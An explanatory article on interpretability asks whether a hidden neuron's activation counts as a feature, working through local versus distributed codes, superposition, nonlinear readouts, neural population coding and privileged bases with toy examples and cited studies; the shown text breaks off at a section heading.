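# Is a hidden neuron's activation a feature when the representation is distributed?

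## What does it mean to call a neuron's activation a feature?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which training tunes until the outputs suit some task. Between the input and output are one or more hidden layers of simple computing elements called neurons. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each neuron computes, so finding out what a network has learned requires looking inside it. Researchers who do this, in the field of mechanistic interpretability, call the things they look for *features*. Examples include stripes on an animal's coat, the plural of a noun, and words of praise. The simplest idea about where to find features is that each hidden neuron is one. A high output from the neuron means that its feature is present, and a low output means that it is absent.

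Treating a neuron's activation as a feature works only if the network stores the information it needs in single neurons. If it stores that information in patterns across many neurons instead, an observer can learn very little from one neuron's activation alone.

### A network with four hidden neurons

Take a network that sorts photographs into tigers, zebras, lions and horses. The input x is the list of pixel values, and the single hidden layer has four neurons. Neuron i multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function σ. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone:

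h_i(x) = σ(w_i · x + b_i)

The number h_i(x) is the neuron's *activation* on that photograph. The vector of all four activations is the layer's *representation* of the photograph. A *readout* is a function, often a weighted sum, that recovers some quantity from the representation. The network's output layer consists of four readouts, each of which computes the score for one animal, and the highest score determines the network's prediction.

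Here are two ways in which training might have arranged the hidden layer, with the activations tidied to ones and zeros.

| Photograph | Local code | Distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| tiger | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| zebra | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| lion | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| horse | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

Both networks classify perfectly. In the local network, the tiger score is h_1. In the distributed network, the tiger score is h_1 + h_2, the zebra score is h_2 + h_3, the lion score is h_3 + h_4, and the horse score is h_4 + h_1. A tiger photograph therefore gets 2 for tiger, 1 each for zebra and horse, and 0 for lion.

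The terms "local" and "distributed" go back to a 1986 chapter, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations*. In a local code, one computing element stands for one entity. In a distributed code, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. The chapter's case for distributed codes rests largely on generalisation. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights that lead out of the active neurons. The pattern for gorillas shares many of those neurons, so the network's predictions about gorillas change too. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections cancel the change on the neurons that all apes share and leave it on those specific to chimpanzees. A network with one neuron per species would need an additional mechanism to generalise this way. Hinton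 and colleagues conceded that a local code makes it easier for a theorist to know what the parts stand for, so they were already describing a trade-off between usefulness to the network and legibility to the observer.

### The neuron definition

Stated exactly, the proposal is this: feature i of a hidden layer is the function that sends an input x to the activation h_i(x).

A layer of four neurons then has exactly four features. Each feature is the whole function, defined on every possible photograph, and an activation is the function's value on one photograph. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the neurons are in the single hidden layer of each MLP block, a small network that the transformer applies separately at every token (a word or piece of a word). Their activations are measured after the nonlinearity and depend on both the text and the token position.

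By this definition, the function need not have a meaning. In the distributed code above, neuron 2 is active for tigers and zebras, so one might call it a stripe detector, while neuron 1 is active for tigers and horses and has no obvious label. Both are features by the definition. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace a lot of confusion to researchers using "feature" both for a component inside the model and for a property of the input. Philosophers distinguish these as the *vehicle* and the *content* of a representation. The neuron definition picks out vehicles, and it takes separate evidence to establish what a given neuron represents, if anything. To conclude that a neuron corresponds to the concept "blue", Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, want its activation to be high whenever the current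 word is "blue" and near zero otherwise. They also want changes to the activation to push the model's output towards or away from blue things.

Much of the definition's appeal is practical. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite activations in terms of a learned dictionary) all need labelled examples or a training run of their own. Neurons need neither, because they are already part of the network. A learned dictionary also reproduces the original activations imperfectly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) list this error as a drawback, along with the resources needed to apply the dictionary throughout a model's training. Experimenters can also switch a neuron off. The crude way is to set its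 activation to zero. Mean ablation instead sets it to its average over a dataset, which is less likely to put the network in a state it never normally enters.

For several years, most researchers nonetheless moved away from studying individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, attribute this to three observations: single neurons fire on many unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and some computations, such as recalling a fact, seem to involve many neurons at once. Several groups went back to neurons in 2026. Cammarata, one of the researchers involved, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the network's own mechanisms are legible enough to study without first training a second model to untangle them.

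### When does a neuron stand for one thing?

Psychologists debated this question about brains before large language models existed. In 2009 Jeffrey Bowers defended the "grandmother cell", the much-mocked idea that a single neuron might code for one familiar person, object or word. The central claim, quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, was that a unit codes for one familiar thing, does not directly contribute to representing anything else, and has an output that an observer can interpret by itself.

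In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), Plaut and McClelland replied that a code is local or distributed only relative to a chosen set of entities. Their example is a model of reading with a layer of letter units below a layer of word units. The letter layer is local relative to letters but distributed relative to words, because each word activates several letter units and each letter unit is active for many words. Likewise, neuron 2 in the animal classifier is part of a distributed code for species but could also be a local code for stripes. Asim Roy drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same reading model in *A theory of the brain* (2012), arguing that the letter units are local because each has a meaning on its own, no matter how many words activate it.

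The reply's second objection is about evidence. Bowers had separated what a neuron *responds to* from what it *codes for*, since a unit for the word "blue" may also respond weakly to "blur". But recordings show only responses, and only to a sample of stimuli. Plaut and McClelland cite a study that presented 27 faces and found one neuron among 850 that responded strongly to one face and weakly to another. That neuron might also have responded to faces the experimenters didn't show. Proving that a neuron responds to only one thing would require testing it on every possible thing. It is also unclear what counts as one thing. A person can recognise a slice of toast they have never seen before, so no neuron can have been reserved for that slice. A neuron for toast in general would miss distinctions, such as those in the bread or the butter, that sometimes matter.

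Bowers thought this objection attacked a view that nobody held. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he restates the answer that grandmother cell theory covers only familiar categories. Under the theory, a single neuron may identify a tulip when its firing passes a threshold, but a person needs a neuron for one particular tulip only if they can tell that tulip from others.

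That deals fairly well with the toast example, but less well with the sampling problem, which applies equally to artificial networks. A neuron that looks like a tiger detector on ten thousand photographs may turn out to respond to wasps. Artificial networks do allow a wider range of experiments, however. Plaut and McClelland observe that knowledge lies in the connection weights, not in the activity, and that deleting the unit for "time" in the reading model would remove the word from the model. Researchers can carry out that deletion on an artificial network as often as they like, and so test what a neuron "codes for" as well as what it "responds to".

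### Other meanings of the word

People now call several things besides neurons features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of the term in mechanistic interpretability alone: neurons, directions in activation space, entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and nodes in a circuit (a subnetwork that explains some behaviour).

Interpretability researchers and deep learning theorists differ even more in what they mean by a feature. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) compares their uses of the term in an appendix headed "What is a feature?" Interpretability researchers mean a component of the network that matches a concept people can understand, but they generally lack a precise mathematical definition of it. Theorists say a network learns features when its neural tangent kernel changes during training. This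 kernel is a function that compares two inputs by how the network's output on each would respond to small changes in the weights. The theorists' definition is precise, but it gives little help to someone who wants to know what the network has learned about zebras. Two people can therefore agree that a network "learns features" while making entirely different claims.

Three alternatives to defining a feature as a single neuron's activation matter most here. The first defines a feature as a direction, a weighted combination of neurons treated as a single axis. The second defines features by statistical correlation across inputs, that is, by which photographs the layer represents similarly, regardless of which neurons are involved. The third, held by theorists, defines a feature as whatever training has changed.

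*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a well-known definition that still depends on neurons. It tentatively defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves qualify because curve detectors appear in one capable vision model after another. A property that today shows up only mixed with others in one neuron also qualifies if a larger model would give it a neuron to itself. Elhage, Hume and colleagues first considered calling any function of the input a feature, but found this too loose, since "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. Requiring that people understand the property seemed too narrow, since a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on chemical structure that no chemist has yet described.

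Elhage and colleagues call this definition "slightly circular". To learn whether stripes are a feature of the small classifier, researchers have to inspect the neurons of a much larger one and decide what each stands for, which was the original problem. A poster on a research forum made the same complaint in *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, asking what sort of thing a large network would dedicate a neuron to. The definition also doesn't specify how large the network must be. It is useful as a statement of what researchers hope to find, but close to useless as a test for a particular neuron, because it assumes that features and neurons coincide in the large network and leaves open whether they do in the one being studied.

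### Four tests for a definition

We can ask the same four questions about any candidate feature, whether it is a neuron, a direction or something else. Does it carry task-relevant information? Does it stay the same when the network is rewritten without changing the function it computes? Does the network use it? Was it learned?

Task-relevant information is what one must know about the input to give the right output. If the four animals are equally common, identifying the animal takes two bits. One neuron of the distributed code supplies one bit, since it narrows four candidates to two. One neuron of the local code supplies only 0.81 bits about the species, but neuron 1 of that code fully determines whether the animal is a tiger. A distributed neuron active for tigers supplies just 0.31 bits on that question. The answer depends on the quantity one wants to recover, so a fair test requires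 specifying that quantity beforehand.

A network can be rewritten because different weights can compute the same function. If neuron 2 is a ReLU, we can double its incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. Its activation doubles, but this is harmless because each photograph keeps its scores and the neuron still singles out the same photographs. Other parts of a network can be rewritten much more freely. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a language model's input. We can mix all their coordinates with an invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the next set of weights. The model still computes the same function, but every coordinate now means something different. A feature that disappears under such a change depends partly on how we write the network.

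A model can also contain information that it doesn't use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes an example in BERT, an early transformer language model. A linear readout recovers a word's part of speech from BERT's hidden states with over 97% accuracy, but when researchers removed the information that such readouts use, the model predicted words about as well as before. Barez and colleagues accordingly require a feature's activation to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it.

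Ablation is the usual way to test whether a network uses a neuron, but even in the toy network the result depends on the value the neuron is set to. Setting neuron 2 of the distributed code to zero makes it appear necessary, because tiger photographs then score the same for tiger and horse, and zebra photographs score the same for zebra and lion. Setting it to its average of 0.5 instead makes it appear unnecessary. The network still labels every photograph correctly, though with half the margin, because neuron 4 carries the same distinction in reverse.

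The neuron definition counts every hidden neuron's activation as a feature, whether or not training produced it. Even the activations of an untrained network with random weights qualify. Kunin and colleagues study networks that start from very small weights, where the training history is unusually clear. Neurons lie dormant, then become active one at a time, and the error drops suddenly each time. When the initial weights are very large, training can fit the task while hardly changing the hidden layer. A neuron in such a network may carry information about stripes, and the output may depend on it, even though the neuron computes almost the same function as it did with its random initial weights.

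## How can a layer hold information that no single neuron shows?

In the animal classifier's distributed code, each neuron still supplied one of the two bits needed to identify the animal. In a larger layer, each neuron can be almost uninformative alone even though the whole layer determines the answer. This can happen in at least four ways. A weak signal may be spread across thousands of neurons. The answer may depend on the combination of neurons' activations. The features may be directions that don't line up with individual neurons, or the layer may represent more features than it has neurons. Each case requires a different kind of readout, and an observer using the wrong kind can miss information that the next layer uses.

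### A weak signal across many neurons

Take a layer of N = 10,000 neurons and a quantity y that is +1 for photographs with stripes and −1 for photographs without. Each activation is a small multiple of y plus noise:

h_i = (3/√N) y + noise_i = 0.03 y + noise_i

Each neuron's noise is independent of the others' and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An artificial network normally gives the same activations each time it processes the same photograph, so "noise" here means the variation in a neuron's activation caused by anything else about the photograph, such as the lighting or the background.

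For an observer who sees only one neuron, the best strategy is to guess "stripes" whenever its activation is positive, which is right about 51.2% of the time. It would take roughly 7,000 labelled photographs for that accuracy to be two standard errors above chance. More than 200 out of 10,000 neurons with no signal would also pass that test by luck.

If we add up the activations across the whole layer, the signals sum to 10,000 × 0.03 = 300, while the independent noises partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only √10,000 = 100. The total is on average three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. This readout is a weighted sum, with equal weights here because every neuron carries the same amount of signal. In practice, an observer would fit the weights to labelled examples.

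If every pair of noises has a correlation of 0.001, the correlation is too small to notice in any one pair, but the layer has about 50 million pairs. The variance of the summed noise rises from 10,000 to 10,000 + 10,000 × 9,999 × 0.001, or about 110,000, so the standard deviation rises from 100 to about 332. The signal is still 300, which is now only 0.90 standard deviations from zero, and accuracy falls to about 82%.

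Each neuron's noise can be split into a private part and a small part common to the whole layer. Averaging 10,000 neurons shrinks the private part to 0.01, but the common part stays at 0.032, slightly larger than the signal of 0.03. Adding more neurons of the same kind barely improves accuracy, which stays below 83% however many there are.

The damage depends on the common noise moving the neurons in the same pattern as the signal. Suppose instead that stripes raise half of the neurons and lower the other half. The best readout now subtracts one half's total from the other's. The common noise cancels, the signals add, and accuracy returns to 99.9% with exactly the same correlations. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, use a standard formula that covers both cases. It measures how well a weighted sum can tell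 two similar stimuli apart:

I = Σ_i |signal|² cos²θ_i / λ_i

Here i indexes the independent axes of the noise, λ_i is the noise variance along axis i, and θ_i is the angle between that axis and the signal. In our layer the squared signal is 9. The noise variance is about 11 along the axis on which all neurons rise together and about 1 along every other axis. The signal is therefore about √(9/11) = 0.90 standard deviations if it lies along the shared axis, and about √(9/1) = 3 if it lies along any other.

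Neuroscientists disagree about whether there is a ceiling on the information a population of neurons can hold as it grows. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* gives a reason to expect one. Cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population, so they inherit its noise along with its signal, and averaging in the cortex cannot separate the two. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports signs of a ceiling in recorded responses to moving patterns. Moosavi and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion after analysing between 17,631 and 21,469 neurons in the visual cortex of each of five mice as they viewed gratings tilted at 43 to 47 degrees. The largest noise components overlapped with the signal, but too little to cap the information. In one mouse, they estimate that information grows roughly as N^0.52, where N is the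 number of neurons, so ten times as many neurons would supply about 3.3 times as much information, compared with ten times as much if the noise were independent. They inferred the absence of a ceiling by extrapolating from fitted curves, though the result held in all five mice and after a correction for the limited number of trials.

### An answer that depends on neurons jointly

Unlike in the previous example, where every neuron carried some information about the answer, no neuron here carries any on its own. Let a and b be two independent units that each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and let y be their product.

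| a | b | y = ab |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

When a is +1, y is equally often +1 and −1, and the same holds when a is −1. The correlation between a and y is therefore exactly zero, as is that between b and y, but a and b together determine y completely. With zeros and ones in place of the signs, this is the logical function XOR, or "exactly one of the two". *Functional Information Decomposition* (2025) measures this in bits. Each input alone supplies 0 bits and the pair supplies 1, so all of the information is "synergy". Most functions are less extreme. For AND, each input alone supplies 0.311 of the 0.811 bits, and only 0.189 bits require the pair.

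A weighted sum of a and b cannot recover their product, y. Suppose w₁a + w₂b + c were positive whenever y is +1 and negative whenever y is −1. Adding the inequalities for the first and last rows of the table gives 2c > 0, but adding those for the middle rows gives 2c < 0, a contradiction. The best weighted sum with a threshold classifies three of the four rows correctly. An observer who fits a linear readout by least squares gets weights of zero and might conclude that the layer carries no information about y.

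A nonlinear readout needs very little machinery. The expression |a + b| − 1 equals +1 when the units agree and −1 when they differ, and two ReLU neurons can compute it:

y = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1

So the very next layer of a network can use information that a linear readout of this layer would miss.

The harder problem is knowing which neurons to combine. If y is the product of ten such units, seeing nine of them reveals nothing about y. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) look for a way to avoid checking every combination. They start from a theorem that any function of n two-valued units can be written as a unique weighted sum of products, one for each subset of the units. The weight on a product measures how much that combination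 matters. There are 2^n subsets, but sampling can estimate the total squared weight of a family of subsets at once. The search discards families whose total falls below a threshold, without examining their members.

Reing and colleagues tested the method on a small network that computes a known function of four inputs. It recovered the importance of each input exactly, while eight common attribution methods were off by 0.08 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method must first reduce every activation to one of two values, which could destroy information carried by small differences in activation. That did not happen in their experiments, but they are unsure how far this result applies to other networks.

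In one of their examples, the output equals the product of units 1 and 2, but unit 3 equals the same product on every input that actually occurs. A search over combinations of units would report that units 1 and 2 encode the output jointly, even though unit 3 already encodes it alone. Finding that two neurons each have zero correlation with the output therefore doesn't establish that no other single neuron in the layer carries the information.

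### Features at an angle to the neurons

A layer without a nonlinearity multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁, and the next layer multiplies the result by W₂. For any invertible matrix Q,

W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)

The network on the right has different hidden activations but exactly the same output. The word embeddings in the previous section could be rewritten in the same way. A rotation illustrates how this rewriting affects individual neurons.

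Let neuron 1 equal s, the amount of stripe in a photograph, and neuron 2 equal m, the amount of mane. Suppose that s and m vary independently and by the same amount. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees gives

n₁ = (s + m)/√2 and n₂ = (m − s)/√2

Neuron 1 now has a correlation of about 0.71 with stripes and the same with mane. Neuron 2 has correlations of the same size, but its correlation with stripes is negative. Each neuron accounts for half of the variance in each property, so neither label fits either neuron. A photograph with s = 2 and m = 1 produces activations of 2.12 and −0.71. The weighted sum (n₁ − n₂)/√2 equals 2, which is s, and (n₁ + n₂)/√2 equals 1, which is m. A linear readout therefore recovers both features exactly, and the next layer's new weights already include this readout.

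Rotation is the mildest of the four cases. In *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, Chris Olah (2023) calls it a "trivial" sense in which a representation can be distributed, since it doesn't change the geometry. The layer's activations for two photographs are as far apart after rotation as before. But rotation does make the layer harder to interpret one neuron at a time.

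Engineers make practical use of this freedom in language models. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking models, relies on rotating the residual stream, the running vector to which each block of a transformer adds its result. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) lays out the algebra for a block of the form F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x). Replace W_in with W_inQᵀ and W_out with QW_out, where Q is a rotation and Qᵀ its inverse. On the rotated input Qx, the new block computes

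QW_out σ(W_inQᵀQx) = QW_out σ(W_in x) = QF(x)

which is the old result, rotated. One obstacle is LayerNorm, a rescaling step in many transformers. It subtracts the average of the coordinates and so treats one direction, the one in which all coordinates are equal, differently from the rest. *SliceGPT* moves that subtraction into the neighbouring weights, and the rescaling that remains is indifferent to rotation.

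In this algebra, the rotation Q cancels before the nonlinearity σ, so every hidden neuron inside the block keeps the same activation even though the coordinates of the residual stream change meaning. The hidden neurons can't be rotated as freely because of the nonlinearity, but training may still produce features that don't align with individual neurons.

### More features than neurons

In *superposition*, a layer holds more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. Two neurons can hold two features at right angles, but with a third feature, some of the directions must overlap.

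Say the features are the presence of a tiger, a bicycle and a teapot, and give them directions 120 degrees apart:

tiger (1, 0), bicycle (−0.5, 0.87), teapot (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions for the features in the photograph. You can read a feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction, adding up the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. The two neurons have no nonlinearity of their own, so their activations can be negative.

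| In the photograph | Neurons | Scores (tiger, bicycle, teapot) | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| bicycle | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| teapot | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| tiger and bicycle | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the readout recovers it correctly. The overlap between any two directions is −0.5, so the active feature pushes the other two scores below zero, where the threshold removes them. When a tiger and a bicycle appear together, each lowers the other's score, and both are read out at half strength. When all three features are active, they cancel out and every score is zero.

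A weighted sum without a threshold fails even on single features, since it gives the bicycle a score of −0.5 when only a tiger is present. A more elaborate readout does better than the threshold by subtracting the lowest of the three scores from all of them and multiplying the results by two-thirds. For the tiger and bicycle together, this turns 0.5, 0.5, −1 into 1, 1, 0, which is correct, and it works whenever at least one feature is absent. The half-strength readings were therefore a fault of the readout, and the two neurons still held the full information. No readout can recover the features when all three are present.

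Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn by themselves to store more features than they have neurons. They trained each network to compress a list of feature values x into a few neurons, h = Wx, and reconstruct it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), penalising the squared error. With five features and two neurons, the result depended on how rarely the features occurred. When all were usually present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

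Their analysis of the error explains why the threshold matters. For a purely linear network with equally important features, the error is roughly

Σ_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²

where W_i is the direction of feature i. The first term is the cost of leaving features out and the second is the cost of overlap, or *interference*. Dropping the teapot and keeping the other two at right angles costs 1. The triangle costs 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so a linear network is better off dropping the teapot. Once a ReLU sits at the end, negative interference costs nothing on photographs with a single active feature. The triangle then costs 0 on such photographs, while dropping the teapot still costs 1. Pairs remain a problem, but they become rare quickly. If each feature appears in 5% of photographs, independently, photographs with exactly one of the three are 19 times as common as photographs with exactly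 two.

In larger layers, interference is usually small but comes from many directions at once. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this as trading accuracy for capacity, with the ReLU suppressing small overlaps and distortion growing as the network packs in more features. How many features a layer can store depends on how they are read out. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how many neurons it takes to store m features if at most k are active at once. Older results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals, show that a number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough if the readout can be any function. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that if every readout has to be a weighted sum, the number must grow almost as fast as k², and a number proportional to k² log m is enough.

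The difference arises because k active features may all shift a readout in the same direction. Keeping the total error below ε therefore requires each overlap to stay below about ε/k, and the number of neurons needed to keep the overlaps that small grows with k². Doubling the number of features active at once roughly doubles the neurons needed in the first case and quadruples them in the second. For a fixed k, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons in both cases. Garg and colleagues also show that giving each weighted sum its own threshold doesn't increase capacity by much. A threshold was enough for the triangle, but it can't generally replace a readout that compares features with one another, as the subtraction above did.

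All of this concerns what a layer could do, or what small networks do on artificial data. Whether large language models store features this way is a separate empirical question.

### Composition and superposition

People often use "distributed" for a different arrangement, in which an object is a combination of meaningful parts. Olah illustrates the difference with coloured shapes, an example he borrows from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. The example has four colours and four shapes, which make 16 objects, and neurons that are either on or off.

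A local code for 16 objects, each combining one of four colours with one of four shapes, needs 16 neurons, one per object. A *compositional* code needs only eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes, and represents a red square by activating the "red" and "square" neurons. The object is distributed over two neurons, but each neuron still represents one property. A third code gives every object its own arbitrary pattern over four neurons, as four binary digits can number 16 items. No single neuron in this code represents anything in particular, and Olah regards it as superposition taken to its limit.

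The codes differ in what a weighted sum can extract. In the compositional code, a weighted sum can pick out everything red, but it cannot pick out black circles and white triangles while rejecting black triangles and white circles, which is the XOR problem again. In the local code, it can make any such selection. In the code with four neurons, it can generally make neither kind, so an observer needs a nonlinear readout even to learn the colour.

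A compositional code can also represent two different scenes identically. A red square beside a blue circle switches on "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", and so does a red circle beside a blue square. The animal classifier's distributed code has the same weakness, since the patterns for a tiger and a lion add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), as do those for a zebra and a horse.

Olah's main argument is that the two strategies compete for the same activation patterns. Four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. They can represent at most four features that occur in any combination, since each combination needs its own pattern, but 16 features that never occur together, since each feature then needs only one. Superposition uses the patterns that would otherwise be reserved for combinations that never or hardly ever occur. A layer can mix the strategies as long as few features are active at a time, for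 instance by representing green as neurons A and B together and square as D and E together.

This matters for Hinton and colleagues' case for distributed codes. Composition lets a layer generalise from chimpanzees to gorillas, while superposition lets it represent more features than it has neurons. The more a layer uses one, the less room it has for the other.

### Removing single-neuron selectivity from a brain recording

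In 2013 neuroscientists published a direct test of whether a population of neurons can carry information after its individual neurons have lost it. Two monkeys had to remember two objects that appeared one after the other. The first came from a set of four and the second from the remaining three. After a delay, the monkeys either judged whether a new sequence matched the old one (recognition) or looked at the two original objects, out of three shown, in the correct order (recall). With two tasks, four possible first objects and three possible second objects, there were 24 conditions. The researchers analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and working memory.

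A neuron usually counts as selective for the task if its average firing differs between recognition and recall. Many of these neurons instead had *nonlinear mixed selectivity*, meaning that they responded to combinations of conditions in ways that adding up their responses to each condition could not reproduce. One fired mostly when object A or D came second, but only during recall and only after object C.

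The researchers then removed the usual kind of selectivity from the data. They added noise to each neuron's responses until its average over the 12 recognition conditions matched its average over the 12 recall conditions, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. They trained a linear readout on the whole population and tested it on new trials. On the original data, accuracy peaked close to 100% for the task and both objects. After the removal, accuracy for the task was at chance early in the trial and rose towards the original level as the monkeys had more to remember. It was higher still with a population of 1,000 neurons resampled from the recorded ones. The researchers could also still decode each object after removing selectivity for that object.

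The *linear* readout worked even though no neuron's average differed between the tasks. No weighted sum's average differs in that case either, but a threshold on that sum can still put most conditions on the correct side, as it did for three of the four rows in the product example. With 24 conditions and sufficiently varied neurons, it can in principle get 23 right.

The same variety lets linear readouts divide the task conditions in many more ways. There are 2²⁴ ways, nearly 17 million, to divide 24 conditions into two groups. The researchers estimated that linear readouts could make essentially all of these divisions from a large enough population with the recorded kind of responses. With simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task, readouts could make fewer than 2⁸, or 256. In recall trials where the monkeys made mistakes, the number of possible divisions fell,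 even though a readout could still identify both objects. This links the mixed responses to behaviour, but only by correlation.

One weakness is that the researchers assembled population responses from separate recordings, which erases most of the shared noise that made the 10,000-neuron layer so much less accurate. They checked the effect of the correlations they had neglected and found it was small.

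Such mixed responses may also depend on how long an animal has practised. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 prefrontal neurons while two monkeys learned an XOR rule from scratch. A blue square or a green diamond predicted a reward, while a blue diamond or a green square predicted none. In the earliest sessions, linear readouts could recover the colour, the shape and the XOR, and the neurons' preferences looked like random mixtures of the three. By the last sessions, the colour and shape readouts had become less accurate, while the XOR readout was as accurate as before. The neurons' preferences had shifted towards the XOR, the only one of the three that predicted the reward.

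## Does anything make the individual neuron special?

In the stripes-and-mane example, rotating a layer mixed two features across two neurons without changing what the network computed, because the layer had no nonlinearity. The neurons in such a layer are an arbitrary choice of axes, so we have little reason to expect any of them to stand for anything. Most hidden layers do have a nonlinearity, and it acts on each neuron separately, which removes nearly all of this freedom to rotate.

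### How a nonlinearity fixes the axes

Let z₁ and z₂ be the sums that two neurons compute before applying their ReLUs. The table follows two photographs through the original layer and through a layer whose incoming weights we have rotated by 45 degrees, as before.

| Photograph | Sums (z₁, z₂) | After ReLU | Rotated sums | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1.41) | (0, 0) |
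| B | (2, −2) | (2, 0) | (0, −2.83) | (0, 0) |

In the original layer, neuron 1 outputs 1 for photograph A and 2 for photograph B, so the next layer can tell them apart. In the rotated layer, both neurons output zero for both photographs. No later weights can restore the difference, so the rotated network can't compute the same function.

Swapping the two neurons is still harmless, because the next layer can swap its weights to match. Doubling z₁ is harmless too, as it was for neuron 2 of the animal classifier. Flipping a sign loses information, because ReLU turns −1 into 0 and the next layer can't recover the original value from 0.

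A ReLU's output has a corner where its input crosses zero, so the layer bends along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0. The next layer's weights can stretch or mix the outputs, but they cannot move the bends. They can therefore undo a change made before the ReLUs only if it maps each line to itself or to the other and keeps the flat side of each bend flat, which limits the change to reordering and positive rescaling.

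Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out the permitted changes for several activation functions. They looked for every invertible matrix A that has a partner B satisfying

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for all z

The next layer can then undo the change by multiplying its weights by B⁻¹.

| Activation function | Changes the next layer can undo |
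|---|---|
| none (a linear layer) | any invertible mixing |
| sigmoid (a smooth step from 0 to 1) | reordering |
| ReLU | reordering and positive rescaling |
| bell curve | reordering and sign flips |
| a power such as z² or z³ | reordering and rescaling by any nonzero number |

GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, also permits at most reordering and rescaling, according to *Relative Representations* (2024).

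Godfrey and colleagues checked the ReLU result on a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy. They changed the weights feeding into one layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 passes through the data. The network lost much less accuracy when the change was a random reordering and rescaling than when it was a random rotation.

### Privileged bases and the residual stream

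Elhage and colleagues introduced the term *privileged basis* for a set of axes that the network treats differently from other directions. A transformer's MLP neurons form one because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. No neuron-by-neuron nonlinearity acts on the residual stream itself, so it does not get a privileged basis this way, and engineers can rotate it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, calls it meaningless to speak of "neurons" in a basis that isn't privileged. However, the common optimiser Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so training can slightly favour the coordinate axes even where the architecture does not.

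A privileged basis gives features a reason to line up with neurons but, as the same review notes, doesn't force them to.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes an experiment that separates the activation function's influence on a trained network's activations from that of the neurons' axes. The experiment used new activation functions that privileged a different set of directions. After training, the activations clustered around those directions and not around the neurons' axes. This is good evidence that the activation function causes the clustering, though activations can cluster around a direction that has no meaning anyone could name.

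A privileged basis also doesn't lead every network to the same neurons. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one trained image classifier to the later layers of another that had started from different random weights. When the connection could only reorder and rescale neurons, the combined network lost less than about 10% accuracy at most layers. A connection that could mix neurons freely still did noticeably better, so the second network's neurons were not just the first network's in another order. This is consistent with *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), which reports that the choice of basis matters, but that a network doesn't need one particular basis to reach a given accuracy.

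### Smolensky's comparison of units and patterns

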